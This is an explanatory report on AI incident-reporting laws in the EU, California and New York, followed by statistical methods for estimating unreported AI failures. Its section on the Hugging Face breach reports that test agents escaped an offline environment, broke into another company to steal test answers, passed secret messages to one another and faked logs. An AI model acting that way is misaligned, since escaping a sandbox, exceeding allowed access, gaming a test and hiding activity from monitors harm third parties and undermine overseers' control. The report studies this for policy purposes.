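| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | For most systems, probably December 2027 |
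| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers as in California | The same definition as in California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act says developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, they have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, delayed several parts of the AI Act but not these duties, according to the National Law Review.

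Article 73's start date is less clear. The article covers high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions, and its definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its original date of August 2026 may formally stand. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so the reporting duty probably has little effect until they apply, in December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office will supervise AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and will receive serious incident reports.

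The American laws are much narrower. California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident that covers four kinds of event: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and, under certain conditions that became important in 2026, a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. Neither an invented football match in a police report nor a wrongful insurance denial would qualify.

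New York's legislature first passed a broader definition than California's. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) quotes an aide to the bill's author, who said the definition could include events that had not yet caused harm. The version that takes effect in January, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), uses California's definition.

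Outsiders will learn little from the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, according to the statute text reproduced by Counsel Stack. From January 2027, it will publish only anonymised and combined information once a year. New York will do the same from 2028. In the EU, developers report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, one unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online,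 then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack.

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. The governor's emergency office receives the reports, and one of its officials told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth part of the law's definition could have applied.

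That part applies only if three conditions all hold: the model used deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and the way it did so demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered the third the hardest to satisfy.

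In July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published the findings of an investigation with Redwood Research, another research organisation. Agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception much more plausible, but the findings were published after the state official had given his view. A developer may not know whether it has to file a report until it has investigated thoroughly, and it may not investigate thoroughly until a report prompts it to.

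California's first annual summary could therefore list no critical safety incidents for 2026, even though OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The AI Incident Database's definition easily covers such break-ins. A zero in California's summary could also result from companies ignoring the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. OpenAI also notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. If the EU's total for 2026 is higher than California's, the difference between their definitions could be enough to explain it.

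### Reports on AI medical devices

American law on medical devices already requires reports that the state AI laws do not. A manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that its device may have contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

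*A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports for roughly 950 devices with AI functions that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system was not good enough to assess whether such devices are safe and effective. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports, many of which lacked important information.

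That concentration doesn't show that the other devices were safe. Patients may use a blood glucose meter several times a day and notice an absurd reading at once. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the error may surface months later, and the hospital may attribute it to the radiologist. The reporting categories also suit a broken device better than software whose accuracy slowly declines as a hospital's patients change, because no single output has to look like a malfunction. MAUDE also doesn't record how often each device is used, so nobody can convert its counts into failure rates.

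A broad duty to report therefore produces useful data only if the people who file the reports can recognise the failure and the forms ask for the facts an investigator would need.

### Proposals for wider reporting, and the case against

GovAI recommends that developers report near misses, and that the reporting duty cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. Both changes would have helped bring the Hugging Face breach under the duty. Its other proposals address earlier steps at which failures go unrecorded. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions would help victims find out whose agent had attacked them. Governments would also test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. GovAI wants independent investigations of the most serious cases. METR and Redwood could investigate OpenAI only because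 the company allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded to the incident.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the duty to report incidents should not depend on how much computing power was used to train a model. An agent built on a smaller model can do serious damage if it has enough autonomy and access to the right tools. They also note that the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what happens to it after release. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm powered by such models. If criminals released one, the victims and the companies running the infected machines would probably know about it long before the model's developer did. Matias and Zhang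 therefore want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, with common standards for what a report contains.

Others want a general reporting system for AI, like those for adverse events in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments could build one in stages without creating a new agency, and use the results to regulate only where real gaps appear. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national incident database in the United States (Bloomberg Government, *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, 2025). In November 2026 California's government published recommendations that include expanded incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not yet acted. New California laws usually take effect the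 following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

There are good reasons not to require a report on everything. California's emergency office defends the current scope of reporting by saying that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Near misses are also hard to define. If they included every time a security system blocked an agent, a large developer might have to report thousands a day, and officials could overlook the important ones. How California should triage incident information is still an open question, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

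Wider reporting duties can also change what companies look for. Arnold and Llerena support broader reporting, but warn that if the duty depends on what a risk assessment finds, a company has a reason to do a weaker assessment or none. In cybersecurity, researchers had found that companies that warned investors about cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that this link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include the warnings whatever their exposure. A vague duty to report near misses could produce similar boilerplate, although the cybersecurity warnings described general risks rather than particular events.

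Cost is a weak objection to the reports that state laws now require, which need only a date, a reason, a short description and a note on whether the model was in internal use. It is a much stronger objection to independent investigations, which need skilled staff and access to confidential systems. Legislators could reserve investigations for serious cases and ask for brief notices about a wider range of events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers how mandatory thresholds can work alongside voluntary channels. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent reports and submit them periodically. If those summaries also gave the number of test runs or agent tasks in the period, officials could calculate how often near misses occur, which they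 cannot do from the individual reports that California and New York require.

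## How can unreported failures be estimated?

The number of reports depends on both how often the system fails and how likely each failure is to be reported, so an evaluator can't estimate the failure rate from reports alone. They need other information, such as a check of outputs that nobody complained about or a second list of failures. Several methods can produce an estimate from this information, but each depends on assumptions, and when those are wrong the estimate can be badly wrong without looking unusual.

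### Random audits

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 200,000 answers in a month, and users make 45 valid complaints, each about a different answer. Experts review 400 answers drawn at random and find 12 wrong. That is 3%, which implies about 6,000 wrong answers in the month. The reporting probability is then 45 divided by 6,000, or 0.75%.

Twelve failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 1.6% to 5.2%, or from 3,100 to 10,400 wrong answers, so the reporting probability could be from 0.4% to 1.5%. The company would have to review about four times as many answers to halve the width of the interval. But even 3,100 wrong answers would be about 70 times the number of complaints, so this small audit is enough to show that users report almost none of the failures.

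The company can also use the audit to interpret later complaints. At a reporting probability of 0.75%, each valid complaint represents about 133 failures. This figure is an average over different kinds of failure, and it holds only while users remain equally willing to complain. Suppose 4 of the 12 wrong answers and 40 of the 45 complaints were about prices. Users would then have reported about 2% of the wrong prices but only about 0.1% of the other mistakes, so multiplying every complaint by 133 would greatly overestimate the pricing failures and miss most of the others.

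An estimate from a random audit covers only the outputs that could have been selected, so it leaves out deleted chats and business accounts if the company can't review them. An audit is also poor at finding rare failures. If the experts had found no mistakes in the 400 answers, there could still have been up to about 1,500 mistakes in the month. If users are still complaining about that month's answers after the audit, the company needs to correct for late reports before it calculates the reporting probability.

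### When reviewers make mistakes

Expert reviewers miss some failures and wrongly flag some good outputs. Medical tests make the same two kinds of error, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to correct for them when estimating how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction for AI models that grade other models' outputs.

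Let s be the share of real failures that reviewers flag, called the sensitivity, and let a be the share of good outputs that they flag by mistake. (Statisticians usually quote 1 − a, the specificity.) If the true failure rate is p, the share of outputs that reviewers flag is

q = p·s + (1 − p)·a

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

p = (q − a) / (s − a)

This is the same equation that would recover a failure rate from complaints, with reviewers in place of users. The advantage of using reviewers is that a company can measure s and a for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from a calibration set, which contains outputs whose correct grades are already known.

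In the chatbot example, reviewers flagged 3% of the answers. Suppose they catch 80% of real failures. The estimate then depends heavily on how often they flag good answers:

| Good answers flagged by mistake | Estimated failure rate | Estimated failures in 200,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75% | 7,500 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 5,100 |
| 2% | 1.3% | 2,600 |
| 3% | 0% | 0 |

False alarms matter so much because nearly all the answers are good. Measuring their rate accurately takes a large calibration set. If reviewers wrongly flagged 2 of 200 good answers, their actual false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, which would be enough to account for all 12 flags. Having a second expert recheck the 12 flagged answers and remove the flags from any good ones would take much less work. The company would then need to correct only for failures the reviewers missed.

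The correction matters less when failures are common. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to an AI model that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper. The model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, the correction reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

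If reviewers are barely better than chance, s and a are nearly equal, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. The estimate then becomes unstable, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns, and a small error in s or a can change it greatly.

The correction fails when an automated reviewer flags nothing, because q is then zero and the formula gives a failure rate of zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case in tests of an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review found 23 distinct defects. The check could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check didn't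 use them, so no statistical correction to its results could recover that information.

### Reviewing more of the risky cases

A simple random sample may contain very few of the outputs that worry a company most. If 10,000 of the 200,000 answers concern medicines, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 of them. The company can instead review 200 answers about medicines and 200 others, as long as it weights the results by each group's share of all answers.

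Each reviewed answer about medicines represents 50 answers, because 10,000 divided by 200 is 50. Each of the others represents 950. If reviewers find 30 mistakes about medicines and 4 elsewhere, the estimated total is

30 × 50 + 4 × 950 = 5,300

The weighted failure rate is 2.65%. Without weights, the company would report 8.5% (34 mistakes in 400 answers), overstating the rate by more than a factor of three.

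This design gives a much better estimate for medicines, but the overall total is still uncertain. Most of that total comes from only four mistakes found among the other answers, and finding one more would add 950 to it. The company still needs to review some of the apparently safe answers, because if it reviewed only answers about medicines, it would find 1,500 failures and miss the 3,800 elsewhere.

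### Hospital incident reports checked against patients' records

American auditors have used random samples to test hospital reporting systems, though their figures don't concern AI. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) started with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. After an initial screening of their records, physicians reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had captured each event.

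Responses from 189 hospitals covered 293 of the events. All of these hospitals had a reporting system, but staff had reported only 40 of those events (14%). Of the 18 events that led to permanent disability or death, staff had reported only 2.

Hospital administrators thought staff had probably considered about three-fifths of all the events not reportable, in some cases because nobody had made an obvious error and in others because the harm was a known side effect. Another quarter were of a kind that staff usually reported but hadn't this time. The administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report.

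Reporting rates can differ too much between types of event for a single multiplier to work. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. If a hospital multiplied all its reports by seven because 14% of events were reported overall, it would estimate seven times the true number of falls and still miss more than half of the catheter events.

The 14% may be somewhat too low, because the office asked about events that were two years old and hospitals may not have disclosed every report. It is also the probability that harm was reported, rather than mistakes, since some of the 293 events were complications that good care could not have prevented.

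The office later repeated the exercise with a random sample of 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had captured 94 of 266 harm events, or 35%, and missed 49%. The office could not tell whether they had captured the remaining 16%, so the true share captured was between 35% and 51%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes many of the omissions to narrow definitions of harm.

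That figure and the earlier 14% measure different things. The 2012 figure covered only incident reporting systems, while hospitals had detected most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time. The later result is better evidence that hospitals can find more harm by looking for it than it is evidence that staff have become more willing to report it. Few of the captured events became known outside the hospitals. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 to federal or state authorities but reported only 5, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

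### Comparing two lists

An audit requires access to the outputs, which regulators and researchers often don't have. If they have two separate lists of failures, they may be able to estimate the total from the overlap. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They tag and release one catch, then check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used it to estimate the number of faults in software.

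Suppose a regulator has a list of 120 failures of an AI system and a consumer group has a list of 80, with 16 failures on both. The regulator has recorded 16 of the group's 80 failures, or 20%. If the lists are independent, it should also have recorded about 20% of all failures, so its 120 failures imply a total of 600. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. With n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the lists and m for the overlap, it is

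N = n₁·n₂ / m

The two lists contain 184 different failures between them, so an estimated 416 are on neither. The formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. Douglas Chapman's version corrects for this:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

It gives about 576, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 360 to 800.

Both estimates depend on matching the entries correctly. If the regulator misses four of the shared failures because the lists describe them differently, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate rises from 600 to 800. False reports also inflate it. If 20 of the consumer group's entries were not failures, and none of them was on the regulator's list, the estimate should be 120 × 60 / 16, or 450.

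The assumption that the lists are independent is harder to check. Suppose newspapers cover 200 of 600 failures, and two databases take all their entries from newspapers. One records 120 of the 200 and the other records 80. If they choose their entries independently, about 48 failures will be on both lists, and the estimate will be 120 × 80 / 48, or 200. That is correct for failures in the news, but it leaves out the other 400, which neither database could have recorded. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both rely mainly on published reports, so an estimate from comparing them would also tend to leave out unpublished failures.

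The estimate can also be too low when the lists come from different sources, because some failures are easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 serious failures and 900 minor ones, and two organisations each independently record half of the serious failures and 5% of the minor ones. Each list then has 95 entries, about 27 of them shared, and the formula gives about 330 failures instead of 1,000. Doing the calculation separately for serious and minor failures recovers the correct totals, but this works only if the evaluator knows which differences matter.

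Sometimes the overlap is too small because people choose between two places to report. A customer who complains to the company may not also tell the regulator. If this cut the overlap in the first example from 16 to 8, the estimate would double to 1,200.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents while a separate program counted their actions exactly. Two activity logs lost records in the same outages, so they tended to miss the same actions. Estimates from these logs alone were usually far too low, and their 95% intervals contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a third record, of what the agents had changed by the end of each run, raised this to 269 runs. The experiment used a single test system, but it suggests that adding a second record of a different kind helps much more than adding one with the same weaknesses.

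A company can create two lists by having two people review the same outputs separately. In a further test of the coffee-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues had two people label 80 conversations independently. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged 9, with 8 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about 17, only one more than the 16 they flagged between them. But the true total is probably higher, because the reviewers worked from the same transcripts and instructions and could easily have missed the same subtle defects.

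### Counting duplicate reports

When several people can see the same fault, the number of repeat reports shows how quickly people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) used this idea to study complaints to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. The city doesn't know when a tree fell, or how many fallen trees nobody reported. But after the first report of a tree, the city knows it is there and can count the later reports.

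Suppose people report a fault independently, at a constant average rate of λ reports a day. An evaluator watches fault i for tᵢ days after its first report and counts mᵢ more. Under these assumptions, the probability of that count follows the Poisson distribution:

(λtᵢ)^mᵢ · e^(−λtᵢ) / mᵢ!

To find the rate that best fits all the faults, the evaluator multiplies these probabilities together and takes the logarithm. Apart from terms that don't involve λ, this leaves

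(Σmᵢ)·log λ − λ·(Σtᵢ)

This expression is largest when its slope is zero, which happens at

λ = Σmᵢ / Σtᵢ

The rate λ is the number of later reports divided by the total observation time. If evaluators count 30 later reports over 300 incident-days, the rate is 0.1 a day and the average wait for a first report is 10 days. The chance that nobody reports a fault during its first t days is e^(−λt). For a fault that disappears after 14 days, this is e^(−1.4), or about 25%. If the city has recorded 100 such faults, there were probably about 133 in total.

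The evaluator has to leave out the first report because a fault enters the records only when somebody reports it. If the 300 incident-days came from 100 faults watched for three days each, including the first reports would give a rate of 130/300, or 0.43 reports a day, more than four times the correct rate. It also matters when observation ends, because an evaluator who stopped just before each second report would always count zero duplicates. The evaluator can stop when an inspector arrives, even if the number of reports so far prompted the visit.

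Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees between 2017 and 2020. They adjusted for the kind of problem, the tree's size and condition, and the risk inspectors had assigned. People in downtown Manhattan still reported comparable problems at about three times the rate of people in Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more college graduates or a larger white population. Differences in population density did not explain these patterns. Reporting rates also varied widely between neighbourhoods in Chicago, although some demographic patterns were different.

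The gap between whole boroughs was smaller but still large. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average delay before the first report was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a less urgent problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 days in Queens. A city that measured need by the number of reports would send too few inspectors to places where people report slowly. A government that relied on complaints to find out where an AI system was failing could similarly overlook failures in places where people are slow to complain.

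Liu and colleagues checked their estimates using Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. They sorted the reported incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. The correlation between the groups' average predicted and actual delays was 0.88, but for individual incidents it was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing kinds of incident or neighbourhoods, but can't reliably date a single failure.

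For AI, the method suits faults that many people encounter independently, such as a search engine's AI summary that shows everyone the wrong phone number for a hospital, or a driverless car stuck at a junction. It can't be used for an error in one patient's notes or a false answer in a private chat, because nobody else can report the same failure. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction between potholes, which strangers report separately, and bed bugs in an apartment, where the people affected probably talk to each other.

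Combining public and private failures in one calculation makes the reporting rate for public failures look too low, because private failures add observation time but no duplicate reports. Liu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by allowing for incidents that could receive only one report. Using their model, they estimated that these made up about two-thirds of the total. Such incidents might include personal requests to prune a tree, or problems with trees that officials had already marked as reported.

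Duplicate reports can also mislead when people influence one another. If a screenshot of a chatbot's mistake spreads online, hundreds of people may report it because they saw the post, which makes the natural reporting rate look too high. The AI Incident Database attaches several news articles to many of its incidents, but these are unsuitable for the same reason, because journalists often write about a story after others have covered it.

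### Decisions whose correct answer is missing

An evaluator of automated decisions may have a complete list of them but know the correct answer for only some, which is called the selective labels problem. A random second review can often solve it. Suppose a benefits office's software approves 9,000 applications and denies 1,000. Officials then decide 300 randomly chosen approvals and 300 randomly chosen denials again, without seeing what the software decided. If they find 6 wrong approvals and 39 wrong denials, the estimated totals are 180 wrong approvals, none of which appeals would have revealed, and 130 wrong denials.

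The second review has to be blind because an official who knows the first decision may simply agree with it. This method treats the official's answer as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that both the software and the officials make.

For some decisions, even a careful reviewer can't tell what the right answer was, because it depends on what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Suppose a bank's AI system flags loan applications as possibly fraudulent, and staff decide whether to approve them. The bank learns whether an application was honest only if it makes the loan. It could approve a small random sample of flagged applications and accept some losses, but a court couldn't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random to test a risk score.

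If chance determines which member of staff handles each application, the bank can learn from differences between them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes studies that used this approach with judges. Suppose two employees each receive 1,000 flagged applications at random:

| | Strict employee | Lenient employee |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 300 | 700 |
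| Approved and honest | 285 | 560 |
| Approved and fraudulent | 15 | 140 |
| Refused, so the answer is unknown | 700 | 300 |

The lenient employee's results imply that between 56% and 86% of the flags are false alarms. The share is 56% if all 300 applications that employee refused were fraudulent, and 86% if they were all honest. The strict employee's approvals alone would suggest 95%. Because the applications were assigned at random, the strict employee should also have had about 560 to 860 honest applicants. Only 285 of them got a loan, so the strict employee must have refused between 275 and 575 honest people.

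The bank can use the same records to test new software. It takes the lenient employee's 700 approvals, whose outcomes it knows, and has the software keep the 300 that look safest. If 9 of these are fraudulent, compared with the strict employee's 15, the software has done better while approving the same number. The bail study by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this method, called contraction, to show that an algorithm could outperform some judges.

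These comparisons fail if assignment isn't random, for example because managers give difficult cases to experienced staff. They also fail if employees affect the outcome other than through their decisions. For example, a lenient employee who phones every applicant might scare off some fraudsters. If every employee is strict, the range stays wide because most of the answers are missing for all of them.

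Without random assignment, a statistician could estimate the missing answers from approved applications with similar paperwork. This works only if the paperwork contains everything relevant that staff knew, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that decision-makers may have information that the records lack. If staff refused applicants who sounded evasive on the phone, approved applicants would be more honest than refused applicants with identical forms, and the statistician would overestimate how many refused applicants were honest.

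When almost nobody with a certain kind of application is approved, there are almost no similar approved cases to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes accepting the experts' judgment when they are very confident. That is reasonable if the experts are usually right, but it would also treat any prejudice they share as correct.

### Bounds when no method applies

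If none of these assumptions is believable, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest possible failure rates, as with the insurance denials that nobody appealed. The economist Charles Manski proposed this approach to missing data in 1989, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026).

Suppose a hospital draws 400 AI-written notes at random to compare with recordings of the consultations, but 60 recordings are missing. Reviewers find serious errors in 17 of the other 340 notes, or 5%. The result for all 400 depends on what the hospital is willing to assume about the missing 60:

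| Assumption about the 60 unchecked notes | Error rate in all 400 notes |
|---|---|
| Anything is possible | 4.3% to 19.3% |
| At most three times as many errors as in the checked notes | 4.3% to 6.5% |
| The same error rate as the checked notes | 5% |

The last row is the most precise but may be wrong. Equipment failure could explain the missing recordings and might also have caused errors in the notes. The hospital would have to defend the compromise in the middle row, perhaps by tracing a few of the missing recordings. All three rows describe only the 400 notes in the sample, so an estimate for the whole hospital would also need to allow for sampling error.

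*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests using Manski's bounds with incident databases. The bounds would be very wide unless somebody had also checked a large share of ordinary uses. If a system has a million uses and a database contains 184 confirmed failures, but nobody has examined the other uses, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.02% to 100%. Auditing even a few hundred random uses would narrow that range far more than adding another hundred incidents to the database.

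## When does a rise in reports mean a rise in failures?

Reports can increase because people use a system more, because it fails more often per use, or because people report more of its failures. Leaving false reports aside, the expected count is E·p·r, so tripling any one of the three triples the count. Suppose a company's chatbot drew 200 valid complaints last year and 600 this year. Any of the last four rows would explain the increase:

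| What changed | Uses | Failure rate | Reporting probability | Valid complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 200 |
| More use | 3,000,000 | 1% | 2% | 600 |
| More failures per use | 1,000,000 | 3% | 2% | 600 |
| More reporting | 1,000,000 | 1% | 6% | 600 |
| All three | 2,000,000 | 0.5% | 6% | 600 |

In the last row, complaints have tripled even though the chatbot has become twice as reliable. A deployer normally knows how often people used its system, so it can adjust for growth in use by dividing complaints by uses. But complaints per use equal p·r, so the deployer can't tell from this ratio whether the system got worse or its users became more likely to complain.

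### When only the reporting changes

Reports can rise without any change in the software. A news story about a chatbot's wrong prices may prompt complaints from customers who would otherwise have blamed themselves. When a company adds a "report a problem" button, people use it to report failures too small to email about. Making refunds easier also brings in reports of small failures, along with claims from people who had nothing to complain about.

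A company can measure how much a complaint button increases reporting by first showing it to a randomly chosen half of its users. Both halves use the same system, so they should experience about the same number of failures. If the half with the button files 450 valid complaints and the other half files 150, the button has tripled reporting. The company can also compare the complaint rate in the half without the button with last year's rate, because those users still report the old way.

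Publicity is harder to deal with because it reaches everyone at once. If complaints about late deliveries double in the same week as complaints about the chatbot, customers have probably become more willing to complain in general. But a story about wrong prices might prompt complaints only about prices, which this comparison would miss. A random audit of outputs from before and after the story would show whether failures rose, though reliably telling a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 outputs from each period.

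A change in reporting can be large enough to mislead the public about how often AI is misused. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects American reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. Its reports linked to generative AI rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* presented the increase as a sign that more people were using AI to create child sexual exploitation material.

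About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and none of those concerned AI-generated material, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Amazon had scanned data for training its AI models and found images already in a database of known child sexual abuse material. The reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, so these finds were counted in the same total as images made with AI, according to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*. Amazon set up its reporting channel only in 2024, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* gives 1.5 million AI-linked reports for all of 2025, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on.

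Without Amazon, about 60,000 reports remain for the first half of 2025, nearly nine times the figure a year earlier. Some of that increase probably reflects more misuse, but other causes contributed. OpenAI filed 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and far more a year later. According to TechStory, a technology news site, the company had invested in its capacity to review such material, which raises the reporting probability, and its weekly users had quadrupled, which raises exposure. TechStory also reported that more of OpenAI's products had begun to accept images, which creates new ways to misuse them and so could raise the number of failures per user.

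### When complaining gets harder

A deployer can reduce the number of complaints it receives by asking for an order number and a screenshot, or by making the form harder to find. Readers may be able to detect this from the share of complaints that turn out to be valid, but not from the total alone.

The service in the earlier example received 200 true reports and about 100 false ones. A tenfold cut in its failure rate reduced the total to 120, of which only 20 were true. A longer reporting form could produce the same total without any change to the software. If it deterred half of the people with a real problem and 80% of those without one, the company would receive 100 true reports and 20 false ones. Five-sixths of the reports would then be true, compared with a sixth after the cut in failures.

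A fall in complaints is therefore stronger evidence that failures fell when the valid share falls too. This test can mislead, because a tiring form might mainly deter people with real but minor problems. The company can also check whether people have started complaining elsewhere, for example by asking their bank to reverse a payment. If it records how many people open the form without submitting it, a jump in that number after a redesign is direct evidence that the new form deters people.

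### A monitoring question and four trajectories

Outsiders who want to know whether AI is becoming more harmful rarely have a deployer's records. Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for them. The analyst first asks how many harmful events of a specified kind occur in a specified period among a specified group of people or systems exposed to a risk. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods.

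The method ranks each estimate by the evidence behind it. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as legally required crash reports. A combination of partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers, ranks second, and a range suggested by experts ranks third. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should decline to give an estimate. Confidence in the final answer is only as high as confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

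Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the two trends place the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

These labels describe directions, not the amount of harm. Total harm still increases in a case labeled "mitigating" if exposure grows faster than harm per use falls.

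The method relies on trends because a constant bias cancels out. If a database records 1% of failures in both years, a doubling of its entries still means that failures doubled. But if it records 1% in one year and 2% in the next, its entries double even if failures stay the same. Mengesha and colleagues therefore assume a fixed way of measuring. They label the trend in AI-enabled data breaches unclassifiable, partly because the measurement wasn't fixed. In an annual report on data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while those recorded across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied Verizon with data. They also found no source showing how many of the attacks used AI.

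### Chatbots and self-harm

As their main example, Mengesha and colleagues ask in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American sought its support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

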